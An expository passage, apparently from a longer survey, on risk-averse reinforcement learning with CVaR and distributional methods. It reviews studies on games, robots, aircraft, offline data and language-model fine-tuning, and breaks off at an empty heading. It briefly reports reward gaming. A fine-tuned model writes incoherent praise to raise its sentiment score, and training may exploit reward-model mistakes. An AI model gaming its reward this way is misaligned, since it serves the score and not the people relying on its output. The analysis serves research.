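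A catastrophe can even raise the return if it ends the episode. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, which is 30 steps away. With γ = 0.99, reaching the goal gives a return of about −26. If crashing ends the episode with a return of −20, the crash is the better outcome under every increasing utility function and every quantile weighting.

Harm that the reward leaves out does not affect the agent's choices. Suppose the reward covers only travel time and damage to the car, and the route that is safer for the car passes a school. Injuries to pedestrians then don't change either route's return distribution. A risk-averse agent would take the route past the school to protect the car, and might injure more people than a risk-neutral agent on the shortcut. Greater aversion to risk in the return makes this harm more likely.

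### When every action is dangerous

Suppose a delivery is worth 10, every route has a 2 per cent chance of a crash that returns −100, and staying at the depot returns 0. The mean return of a trip is 7.8, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 is −12, so an agent that maximises this CVaR never leaves. This is the right choice if staying put is harmless. But if the cargo is medicine and the reward omits the harm to patients who go without it, the agent avoids crashes at the expense of those patients.

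CVaR can also be the same for different actions when the danger is high, as it was when a flood could hit either route. Suppose one road has a 15 per cent chance of returning −20, another has a 40 per cent chance, and both otherwise return 10. Both have a CVaR of −20 at α = 0.1. The mean and exponential utility still differ between the roads, with exponential utility valuing them at −3.5 and −11.6 when a = 0.1.

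### Training only on the worst episodes

An agent may never learn a safer policy even when one exists. A common way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst α share and adjust the policy to improve those. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) showed that this can discard every example of the behaviour the agent needs to learn, a problem they called "blindness to success".

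One example is a maze with a short path and a long one. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1, up to a total of 32. In a fifth of episodes, a guard on the short path deducts an average of 32 points. The short path has the higher mean return, and the long path has the higher CVaR at α = 0.05. The standard algorithm learned from only the worst 20 episodes in each batch of 400.

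During training, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these was among the worst 20. The worst 20 were usually episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target, all with a return of −32. The algorithm weights each episode by how far its return lies below the α-quantile. The quantile was also −32, so every weight was zero and learning stopped.

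Greenberg and colleagues prove that a larger batch doesn't solve this. If a share β of episodes has the same lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n training steps is at most

n exp(−2N(β − α)²),

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the probability over a million steps is less than one in ten million. Adding episodes makes it smaller still.

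Greenberg and colleagues' remedy starts training with α = 1 and gradually lowers it to the target, so that the agent learns from successful episodes first. The algorithm also deliberately samples more episodes with a guard. Both parts were necessary in the maze. The agent took the short path when α was lowered gradually without the extra guards, and it stayed stuck with the extra guards alone. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. They found similar limitations in distributional agents, so learning the whole return distribution doesn't by itself remove the problem.

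*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) offers a remedy that doesn't need such control. An agent can learn the quantiles below α through Bellman-style updates that use every episode. Adding the average of these quantiles, which equals the CVaR, to the usual training objective speeds up learning without changing the goal. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) addresses the shortage of extreme samples by fitting a standard curve to losses above a lower threshold and extrapolating to more extreme losses. In a financial hedging problem, this reduced losses in extreme scenarios.

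### Larger penalties and explicit limits

A designer who wants fewer crashes could raise the penalty for crashing. On the shortcut, a risk-neutral agent switches to the safe route once a crash returns less than −30, because at −30 the shortcut's expected return is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8, the same as the safe route's.

For a single decision with one kind of crash, a penalty can do everything CVaR does. If the crash probability p is below 0.1, the shortcut's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10 − 300p. A risk-neutral agent would give it the same value if a crash returned −290. The penalty also still distinguishes more dangerous roads from less dangerous ones when p is above 0.1, and the agent can use ordinary Q-learning without keeping track of past rewards. A penalty is therefore the better tool when the designer can specify the catastrophe, detect it and choose a suitable penalty for it.

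A risk measure is more useful when bad outcomes take many forms. A trip might go badly because of a combination of delays, repairs and wasted fuel, none of which the designer would have marked as a catastrophe. CVaR gives extra weight to any such combination that puts the total return in the lowest tail. It is also the natural choice when the designer suspects that the learned probabilities are wrong by up to a known factor.

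With both methods, the crash probability that the agent accepts depends on how much it gains by taking the risk. The shortcut saves 2 on a normal trip. A risk-neutral agent would refuse it at a crash probability of 1 per cent only if a crash returned less than −190, and at 0.1 per cent only if a crash returned less than −1,990. If the shortcut saved more, the penalties would have to be larger.

An explicit constraint sets the acceptable level of risk by having the agent maximise its return while keeping a separate expected cost within a limit. If each crash has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the crash probability. A standard algorithm subtracts a penalty λ per unit of cost from the return, raising λ while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. With a limit of 1 per cent, the best policy takes the shortcut at random on one trip in five, for a mean return of 8.1. The penalty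 settles at λ = 10, which lowers the total return for a crash to −30 and makes a risk-neutral agent indifferent between the routes.

A constraint is preferable when the limit comes from a regulation or an engineering standard, or when people can't agree on how large a penalty to assign to the harm. It still requires a signal that records the harm, and it can't be met if every available policy exceeds the limit. A limit on expected cost also does not distinguish one accident with a cost of 100 from a hundred accidents with a cost of 1 each, so some algorithms limit the CVaR of the cost instead.

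McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm of this kind in a version of the guarded maze. Although the long path met the limit, the agent took neither path when the guard appeared rarely enough. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration, saying that the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and didn't try it often enough to correct the mistake. When the agent instead explored using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, it learned to take the long path.

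## Do risk-averse agents suffer fewer catastrophes in games and simulations?

In simulations where researchers counted catastrophes, risk-averse agents have usually had fewer than risk-neutral ones. Most studies instead report average scores or the average of the worst returns, and either figure can improve while the number of crashes stays the same.

### Scores in Atari games

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues tested several risk settings for their implicit quantile agent on six Atari games (Assault, Asterix, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders). Two settings were risk-averse (CVaR at α = 0.1 and a Wang weighting), one was risk-seeking (a Wang weighting with the opposite sign) and one used the prospect-theory function. They compared each with the same agent choosing actions by mean return. They measured success by average score and do not state the number of training runs.

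Both risk-averse settings clearly raised the score in Asterix and Assault. CVaR, the more risk-averse of the two, lowered it somewhat in Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking setting scored much lower than the risk-neutral agent in three of the six games, and the prospect-theory setting made almost no difference.

An agent that maximised its average score perfectly could not be outscored on average, so the risk-neutral agent must have fallen short of the best possible average in Asterix and Assault. Dabney and colleagues do not establish why, but they suggest that caution may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games.

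Discounting could explain why an agent needs a risk-averse rule. Suppose a game pays 1 point per step for as long as the agent survives. With γ = 0.99, the agent values survival at about 100 points, even if it could play for another 5,000 steps. It would therefore risk dying for a bonus far smaller than the points it could lose. Giving early deaths extra weight would partly correct this.

A direct test would compare how long cautious and risk-neutral agents survive. Lim and Malik's later experiment on Asterix measured returns instead, so it is only indirect evidence. Their per-step agents had lower average returns than risk-neutral ones, so the gain Dabney and colleagues found in this game may depend on the risk level or training details.

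### Three small grids

Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, designed three grids of nine cells in which the route with the highest average return is not the safest. Their agent learns the return distribution and picks the action with the highest value of

w × (mean return) + (1 − w) × (10 per cent quantile of the return),

with w = 0.5. They call this a utility function, but it differs from the utility functions of economics because it doesn't convert each return into a utility before averaging. The baseline was DQN. With w = 1, their agent and DQN performed about equally, so the differences below come from the risk rule and not from learning a distribution.

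In the "risky rewards" grid, the agent chooses between two equally distant goals. One gives a reward of about 0.3, and the other gives about 1 with probability 0.75 and about −1 otherwise. In "risky transitions", a random wind can hold the agent back on the shorter route. "Risky grid world" has both wind and a trap that gives a reward of about −2 a quarter of the time.

| Grid | Mean: DQN | Mean: cautious agent | 10% quantile: DQN | 10% quantile: cautious agent | Risky route wins if w is above |
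|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.25 | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| Risky transitions | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Risky grid world | 0.35 | 0.33 | −1.03 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

The last column follows from the other four. In the risky grid world, acting cautiously lowers average reward by only 0.014, so almost any weight on the quantile is enough to change the agent's route.

Théate and Ernst don't count bad outcomes, but the rate can be inferred from the design of the risky-rewards grid. DQN heads for the riskier goal and receives a reward of −1 in a quarter of its runs, while the cautious agent accepts a return that is 0.2 lower on average to avoid that outcome.

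These dangers are all common enough to affect the 10 per cent quantile. The shortcut's crash is too rare to affect it, so an agent using this rule would value the shortcut at 9.25 and take it. Théate and Ernst's method also works with CVaR, which would take the crash into account, but they chose the quantile because it is popular and easy to compute.

### Rewards with added noise

Luo and Delage tested their quantile-based addition to CVaR training on three tasks in which they could check whether the agent behaved cautiously. In each task, they added noise with an average of zero to the rewards in one part of the environment:

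- In a maze, each step costs 1 and the goal pays 10. One cell on the shortest path adds noise with a standard deviation of 30.
- In Lunar Lander, a successful landing pays 100. Landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 100.
- In Inverted Pendulum, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, for up to 300 steps. On one side of a line, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 10.

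Caution adds a few steps in the maze and need not lower the average return in the other two tasks, but it raises CVaR substantially. For a normal distribution, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so the noise on the right half of the landing area lowers it by 140 points. An agent that balances the pole on the noisy side for all 300 steps accumulates noise with a standard deviation of 10 × √300, or about 173. Its mean return is still 300, but its CVaR is about 58.

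Most methods had trouble learning to be cautious. Plain CVaR training never learned a reasonable policy in the maze in ten runs, because the worst episodes tended to have the same return, as in Greenberg and colleagues' maze. In Inverted Pendulum, it learned to avoid the noise, but slowly.

Return capping learned much faster. It rewards the agent for progress towards a threshold, as the shortfall rewards of Muni and colleagues do, but the policies in this comparison did not take the stock as an input. Return capping reached high average returns in all three tasks but did not reliably avoid the noise in any of them. A third method, which trains a network to predict whether an episode will end in the worst α share, failed in both the maze and Lunar Lander.

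Luo and Delage's own method was the only one that combined high returns with consistent caution in all three tasks. In Lunar Lander, it landed on the left almost every time and had the best CVaR. Luo and Delage left out Lim and Malik's threshold method because it hadn't worked very well in an earlier comparison.

None of these figures measures crashes or other harm. The noise is as likely to produce a gain as a loss, and the agent's only reason to avoid it is the risk measure. The experiments are a good test of whether an algorithm can learn the best policy for its objective, but not of whether that policy is safer.

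### Catastrophes in tree search

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, counted catastrophes in five tasks. They studied Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates thousands of possible continuations before choosing a move and runs more simulations for moves that look promising. Ordinary versions store a single estimated value for each move. Their two planners, CATSO and PATSO, store a distribution of returns for each move and choose by its CVaR, plus a bonus for moves they have tried less often. CATSO keeps probabilities on a grid of returns, much like C51. PATSO keeps the simulated returns themselves and merges the closest ones when there are too many.

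The baselines were three ordinary planners. Trinh and colleagues ran every planner with 50 random seeds and 200 test runs per seed, for a total of 10,000 test runs per planner on each task. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a catastrophe.

| Task | What counts as a catastrophe | α | Ordinary planners | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | Going for the treasure and losing 10 | 0.25 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
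| Guarded maze | A severe penalty from a guard | 0.25 | 30–31% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Betting game | Bankruptcy | 0.25 | 11–12% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Windy shortcut | Falling off a cliff | 0.05 | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Road network | The largest cost on a high-risk road | 0.05 | 1.4–1.7% | 1.7% | 0 |

The planner that used CVaR had far fewer catastrophes in nine of the ten comparisons. In the other, CATSO did no better than the ordinary planners on the road network.

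Trinh and colleagues say that the ordinary planners remained competitive on average return, but don't tabulate the averages. For some tasks, the payoffs show roughly how much caution lowered the average return.

Risk aversion lowered the average return only slightly in the guarded maze. The guard's reward is one of −60, −30, 0, 30 and 60 and averages zero, so a planner that avoids the guard loses, on average, only 1 point for each extra step. The planners could simulate both paths before moving, so they also avoided the problem that standard CVaR training had in Greenberg and colleagues' similar maze.

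On the windy shortcut, an agent loses 1 point per step, gains 5 for reaching the goal and loses 20 for a fall. Each windy cell has a 2 per cent chance of causing a fall, so the ordinary planners' 4 per cent fall rate is what crossing two such cells would produce. Their average return was at most 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 20 = 4. The cautious planners' worst 5 per cent of runs returned 0, so their average return was at least 0. Caution therefore lowered the average return by at most 4 points.

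The treasure pays 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for a mean of 194, while the safe option pays 2. The cautious planners always chose the safe option. At α = 0.25, the worst quarter of attempts are all failures, so the treasure's CVaR is −10 however large the prize is. Few designers would want this objective, although it produced the perfect safety record in this task. A planner of this kind would try for the treasure only if α were above about 0.61. A risk-averse agent with the utility function log(25 + z) would value the treasure at about 37 and try for it.

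In the betting game, the planner makes six bets, choosing how much of its money to stake on each. PATSO went bankrupt less than half as often as the ordinary planners, but the worst quarter of its runs still returned −13.7 on average, compared with −16.0 for theirs. The bankruptcy count leaves out runs that lose nearly everything. The worst quarter of CATSO's runs averaged −5.6, but with a standard deviation of 5.6 across seeds.

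The null result on the road network may have a simple explanation. Each step on a road has a small, medium or large cost, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

| Road | Possible costs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| Street | 2, 3, 5 | 3.4 |
| Main road | 3, 4, 7 | 4.8 |
| Highway | 1, 2, 10 | 4.8 |

Highways are dangerous and also lower the average return, so even a planner that ignores risk would tend to avoid them. That would explain why the ordinary planners had so few catastrophes.

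PATSO's worst 5 per cent of trips cost 28.2 on average, almost exactly the cost of seven steps on lanes. The ordinary planners' worst 5 per cent averaged about 31.7, close to the 31.1 expected from seven steps on streets. PATSO's worst trips therefore cost about 3.5 less, but if the planners took those routes, its average trip cost about 4 more (28 instead of 23.8).

CATSO chose riskier roads than PATSO here, even though it estimated the best achievable risk-adjusted value more accurately, with an error of 1.4 compared with PATSO's 5.1. A poor value estimate therefore doesn't explain why CATSO recommended risky moves.

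Two features of the set-up favour the cautious planners. Trinh and colleagues tuned α separately for each task, choosing from four levels in preliminary runs (they tuned the baselines' settings too). A designer who can't risk catastrophes during tuning couldn't choose α this way. The planners also had an exact simulator, so they never had to rely on a learned model of rare events.

### Craters, obstacles and restricted areas

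The robot in the experiment receives a penalty of 1 for fuel at each step and 10 for entering a crater, and control errors sometimes move it in the wrong direction. Muni and colleagues trained it with ten random seeds and collected 10,000 test trips for each policy, at levels of α from 0.01 to 1.

As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and its worst returns improved. At low α, its CVaR was better than that of a risk-neutral policy, but it used more fuel. At α between about 0.5 and 0.6, the robot switched from a corridor along the bottom of the map to a longer, safer route.

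The crater count is discounted, so later entries count for less. A policy could score better by entering craters later instead of less often, and the agent has an incentive to do so because its objective is the CVaR of the discounted return.

A study of safety-aware control gave a less encouraging result. In *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression*, Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car-like robot to reach as many goals as possible in 1,000 steps while avoiding ten obstacles and ten restricted areas. Hitting an obstacle or crossing a restricted area produced a "violation cost", which they recorded separately from progress towards the goal.

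Their agent learns 32 quantiles, and its training loss includes a penalty when the CVaR of the violation costs differs from a set limit. They compared it with an agent that had no penalty and one whose penalty used the average violation cost. Each was tested on 100 episodes:

| Penalty in the training loss | Goals reached | Average violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 0.05 |
| Average violation cost | 329 | 0.06 |
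| CVaR, worst 10% | 448 | 0.05 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 448 | 0.05 |

Enwerem and colleagues write in their abstract that the method reduces collisions, but its violation cost is the same as without any penalty. The most favourable reading is that the robot reached nearly twice as many goals with the same amount of harm.

It is doubtful that the risk penalty caused even that improvement. In the loss as written, the penalty depends only on violation costs recorded in past episodes. These costs don't change with the network's weights, so the penalty adds nothing to the gradient that trains the network. The training targets also still use the action with the best mean. This would explain why the two CVaR levels gave identical results. The extra goals would then have another cause, such as chance differences between training runs.

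### When caution changes the outcome

A short calculation explains much of the variation between tasks. Suppose a risky route normally returns g more than a safe one, but with probability p its return is D lower than normal. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky route if g is greater than pD. If p is below α, an agent that maximises CVaR takes it only if g is greater than pD/α. The two agents therefore choose differently only when

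pD < g < pD/α.

For the shortcut, g = 2 and D = 30, so pD = 1.5 and, at α = 0.1, pD/α = 15. Because the gain g is between pD and pD/α, only the cautious agent takes the safe route.

If g is below this range, both agents stay safe, so caution shows no benefit. The highways in the road network are probably an example, since they offer no average saving over streets. If g is above the range, both agents take the risk, as they do on a road where disaster is very rare. Caution can therefore help only if the loss is rare or small enough for a risk-neutral agent to accept, but large enough to matter after CVaR multiplies its probability.

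When p is at least α and the bad outcome is worse than the safe return, the range has no upper limit, so the cautious agent refuses the risk however large the prize. This happened with the treasure, and it is why a low catastrophe count can be a misleading measure of success.

A better measure is the average return the agent gives up per catastrophe avoided, (g − pD)/p. On the shortcut, this is 0.5/0.05 = 10 per crash, on top of the damage already counted in the return. On the windy shortcut, it is at most about 100 per fall. With the treasure, it is 192/0.6 = 320 for each loss of 10. Caution looks sensible on the first shortcut and absurd with the treasure, although the agents avoid every catastrophe in both cases.

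The agent also has to be able to find the safe route. In the guarded maze, simulation was enough for it to do so. In Luo and Delage's maze, there was a safe path and plain CVaR training had the right objective, but the agent didn't learn to use either the safe path or the other one.

Most of these tasks had a safe route by design. Trinh and colleagues, Théate and Ernst, and Luo and Delage all chose or modified their tasks so that the cautious policy would differ from the risk-neutral one. Luo and Delage left out two simulated running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, because agents could earn high returns while wandering near the start, which made it unclear what cautious behaviour would look like. They describe designing tasks with clear and practically relevant risks as a research problem in its own right. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often caution would help in tasks not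 designed to reward it.

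## Do the benefits carry over to robots, recorded data and language models?

In most of the simulations where caution prevented catastrophes, the agent could observe everything relevant and practise as often as it needed. A robot's sensors miss some of what is around it. An agent that learns only from recorded data can't practise at all, and a language model's results vary mainly because it picks its own words at random. Risk-averse training has helped in all three settings, but it protects against different things in each, and the evidence is uneven.

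### One robot, many levels of caution

*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* describes a small wheeled robot that must pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. In the "narrow" setting it senses only what is ahead, and in the "sparse" setting it measures distances in only one in every ten directions. Its return is uncertain partly because it can't detect every obstacle or predict how the obstacles will move.

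The agent, RC-DSAC, takes the risk level α as an extra input to both its actor and its critic. During training, the algorithm draws a random α for each episode. When the network later learns from a recorded step, the algorithm draws a new α, so the network can learn about many risk levels from the same step. The agent chooses actions by the per-step rule.

The researchers tested each agent on 500 simulated episodes in 50 unfamiliar environments. A collision subtracts 10 points but doesn't end the episode, so an agent can average more than one collision per episode. SAC, the baseline, is a soft actor-critic agent that learns only average returns.

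| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |
| Risk-neutral, collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| RC-DSAC, power weighting, k = 2.5 | 0.48 | 512 | 0.17 | 479 |

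The best evidence that caution helps is the comparison between α = 1 and α = 0.5, because both results come from the same network. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 cut collisions by about half in both settings, with little change in reward. In the narrow setting, the agent lost about 13 points of reward per collision avoided. Lowering α to 0.25 did not reduce collisions further in that setting, and the agent lost about 114 points per collision avoided compared with α = 1.

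The comparison with SAC is less informative about risk, since RC-DSAC had fewer collisions even when it was risk-neutral. The comparison with the doubled penalty has the same problem, because although CVaR at α = 0.5 also at most doubles the weight of the worst outcomes, the agent with the doubled penalty didn't learn a return distribution. The researchers didn't test penalties above double, or a distributional agent trained only to be risk-neutral. RC-DSAC's own risk-neutral setting, α = 1, is at the edge of its training range, where the network may be less accurate.

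Agents trained in simulation also drove a real robot along a 53.7-metre course through an office. Each agent made one run in each direction. SAC had three collisions on one run and two on the other. RC-DSAC had two collisions in eight runs, both at its less cautious settings. DSAC agents, each trained for a single risk setting, had none in eight runs. The DSAC agent with α = 0.25 took 141 and 128 seconds, while most of the other runs took between 104 and 116. These results are encouraging, but two runs per agent are too few to estimate a collision rate, and no risk-neutral distributional agent was tested.

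The researchers included the power weighting because it had worked well in robotic grasping. They cite Bodnar and colleagues (2020), whose distributional agents outperformed non-distributional ones on data from real grasps.

### An aircraft close to a stall

*Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, Liu and van Kampen, 2023) trained agents to control the pitch and roll of a simulated Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The agents don't observe airspeed or altitude, which affect how the aircraft responds, so the same action can have different results in situations that look identical to the agents. The risk-averse version used DSAC with a Wang weighting of b = 0.5.

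In ordinary flight, learning a return distribution made training much more consistent, but risk aversion made almost no further difference. Over ten training runs, the average return was −149 (standard deviation 177) for SAC, −122 (32) for risk-neutral DSAC and −118 (31) for risk-averse DSAC.

Seres and colleagues asked the two DSAC agents for a climb too steep for the aircraft to hold without stalling (losing lift because the wing meets the air at too great an angle). The risk-neutral agent kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft began to oscillate and lose height. The risk-averse agent stopped short of the requested angle and kept climbing steadily.

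The risk-averse agent had the lower return in this test. The reward measures only how closely the aircraft follows the requested angles, with no penalty for stalling. Caution helped prevent stalls because the critic happened to predict a wide range of returns near them, which the agent treated as risk. On the route past the school, discussed earlier, greater caution made the harm missing from the reward more likely. A designer who wants to prevent stalls would do better to penalize them in the reward.

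Seres and colleagues argue that their agent avoids both intrinsic and parametric uncertainty, and that the distinction between them doesn't matter for safety. The second claim is reasonable, because a pilot should avoid unfamiliar conditions as well as unpredictable ones. But a learned return distribution needn't widen where data is scarce, as the example of twenty crash-free trips on the shortcut showed. The near-stall test covers only one manoeuvre in a simulator with perfect sensors, and the study reports no crash or stall rates.

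### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded transitions. It is attractive in medicine and finance, where experiments are expensive or dangerous, but the agent must then deal with uncertainty from limited data as well as randomness in the environment.

Suppose the records cover a thousand trips on the safe route, twenty on the shortcut and none on a third road. Crashes on the shortcut happen at random, so the twenty trips may include none, and the agent can't make any more. For the third road, the network can only extrapolate from the other two. If its estimates happen to be around 12, the agent takes that road. Practice would soon reveal the mistake, but this agent can't practise before deployment. Giving the low quantiles more weight doesn't help, because they are guesses too.

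Offline methods therefore combine tail weighting with a rule that discourages actions unlike those in the data. In 2021, Urpí and colleagues introduced ORAAC, which adds a distributional critic and risk-sensitive choice of actions to an algorithm that keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. The same year, Ma and colleagues (a different Ma from the one who worked on DSAC) published CODAC, which builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), an algorithm that counteracts overestimates of actions with little support in the data. Both methods apply their risk measure at every step.

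Moghimi and Ku instead optimise the static risk of the whole return, using their utility function with several kinks. One version imitates the recorded actions but gives each a weight of

exp(A/λ),

where A is the action's risk-adjusted advantage over the current policy's average action and λ is a setting that controls how selective the imitation is. With λ = 1, an action with A = 2 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with A = 0. Actions that never occur in the records get no weight.

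The other version, TD3BC-MC, adds tail weighting to an existing offline algorithm, TD3BC. It trains the policy to maximize the risk-adjusted value of its chosen action, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded one. "MC" refers to the mix of mean and CVaR in the objective.

Moghimi and Ku tested both versions on a simulator of HIV treatment and on three simulated robots. In the HIV task, the agent sets the doses of two drugs every 20 days for 1,000 days, and the drugs' effectiveness varies from step to step. The robots are a walker, a hopper and a runner. Each step has a one in ten chance of a large penalty if the walker or hopper leans too far or the runner goes too fast. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table gives averages over five training runs, with CVaR at α = 0.1 for HIV and 0.2 for the robots.

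| Task | Mean: TD3BC | Mean: TD3BC-MC | CVaR: TD3BC | CVaR: TD3BC-MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Walker2D | 86.3 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 52.8 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Hopper | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 43.4 |

Tail weighting clearly improved HIV treatment. The gain in Walker2D is less certain, because TD3BC's CVaR had a standard deviation of 20 across training runs. In Hopper, the risk-averse agent did worse even on the measure it was meant to improve.

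Moghimi and Ku suggest that such losses may come from noise in the low quantiles, which are estimated from fewer samples. Their online results fit this explanation. When the agent could collect its own data in Hopper, the same objective did no harm. The cautious version scored 99 on CVaR and the risk-neutral one 95, a difference well within the variation between runs.

ORAAC and CODAC had a lower CVaR than TD3BC-MC in all four tasks. In HIV treatment, CODAC scored 10.9, while CQL, the risk-neutral algorithm it builds on, scored 35.1. Moghimi and Ku think that being conservative about both unfamiliar actions and risk at every step may have kept the agent away from the better states. CODAC adds both a risk measure and a distributional critic to CQL, so comparing the two algorithms can't separate the effects of these additions.

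A test with real market prices shows a limit that no choice of risk measure can remove. The agent divided its money each day between American shares, gold and cash. Moghimi and Ku trained an ordinary agent on the first 80 per cent of twenty years of prices and used the record of its training to teach the offline agents. They then tested those agents on the remaining years, which none of them had seen:

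| Strategy | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, risk-neutral | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| TD3BC-MC, 20% mean and 80% CVaR | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| TD3BC-MC, CVaR only | 87.4 | 33.2 |
| Equal amounts in all three | 89.0 | 40.8 |

The cautious agents stayed cautious in new years, though the CVaR-only agent's score had a standard deviation of 41 across training runs. But splitting the money equally, which requires no learning, beat both cautious agents on both measures. Moghimi and Ku explain that the agent that produced the data had traded aggressively, so the records contained few examples of a balanced portfolio. Because an offline agent is trained to avoid untested actions, it can't become much more cautious than the agent that produced its data.

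### Fine-tuning against toxic text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The next state is completely predictable because it is the old text plus the new token. In the usual form of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model scores the finished response, and the language model learns to raise its average score. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

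The randomness in this return comes from which prompt a user sends and which tokens the model samples. Risk aversion therefore protects against hostile prompts and unlucky samples, but not against harmful text that the reward model wrongly scores as good.

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J with CVaR. In one task, the models had to finish film reviews on a positive note, and in two others they had to continue potentially offensive text without toxicity. The algorithm ranks a batch of prompts and completions by reward and trains on the worst ones. It introduces risk aversion gradually to avoid blindness to success, as Greenberg and colleagues did. It also starts from a model that has already learned from positive or non-toxic examples.

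Because the batch mixes harmless and hostile prompts, most of its worst completions come from the hostile ones. Suppose nine prompts in ten are harmless and lead to toxic text 1 per cent of the time, and the rest are hostile and do so half the time. Then 5.9 per cent of all completions are toxic, and 85 per cent of those come from hostile prompts, so training on the worst 5 per cent of completions mostly means training on hostile prompts.

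Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method outperformed ordinary RLHF across all prompts, with the largest gains on the most negative or toxic ones. As with the higher Atari scores, the better average means that ordinary training had not reached the highest possible average reward, which is its objective.

The scores don't measure whether the text makes sense. In one published example, the prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model adds that the acting is fantastic and that the reviewer will watch the film over and over. The sentiment score rises from −2.99 for the prompt to +0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary RLHF continuation.

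In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models an adjustable α, much as RC-DSAC did for the robot. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. Another network learns the threshold in the CVaR formula for each prompt and risk level. They trained the models at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested them at the levels in between.

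The table shows some of their results for a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. Lower toxicity and higher sentiment are better.

| Training | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% | Positive sentiment, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
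| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.086 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.094 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable, α set to match the test | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as separate models trained for each level of caution, and it needs only about 1 per cent more parameters. Telling an untrained model how cautious to be had little effect on toxicity, which was still 0.39 in the worst fifth of responses.

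For toxicity, though, there seems to be little reason to adjust α. The model fixed at α = 0.1 did about as well as the adjustable one at every level tested, and also on a separate test of harmful answers. Only the film reviews showed a trade-off between the tail and the average, and their scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

A short derivation suggests why. Liu and colleagues apply CVaR separately for each prompt, to the reward after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the original model. For a response y, this is

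G(y) = r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the new and original models' probabilities of producing y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy with the highest mean G is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)/C,

where C makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the first formula gives G(y) = λ log C, which is the same for every response. The worst tenth of responses then has the same average as all of them. Since CVaR can never exceed the mean, no other policy can have a higher CVaR.

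A model that reached this optimum would therefore behave identically at every α. The differences in the table must arise because real models and training runs fall short of it. Caution may still be a good way to train an imperfect model, but changing α doesn't change the ideal behaviour. This argument doesn't apply to Chaudhary and colleagues' objective, because its tail covers different prompts.

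Both studies rely on automatic scores. Liu and colleagues checked their results with a second language model as a judge, but not with human raters. They warn that training against a reward model can exploit its mistakes. They offer no rule for choosing α, but recommend that operators in fields such as medicine restrict users to a tested range of values.

### Disagreement between annotators

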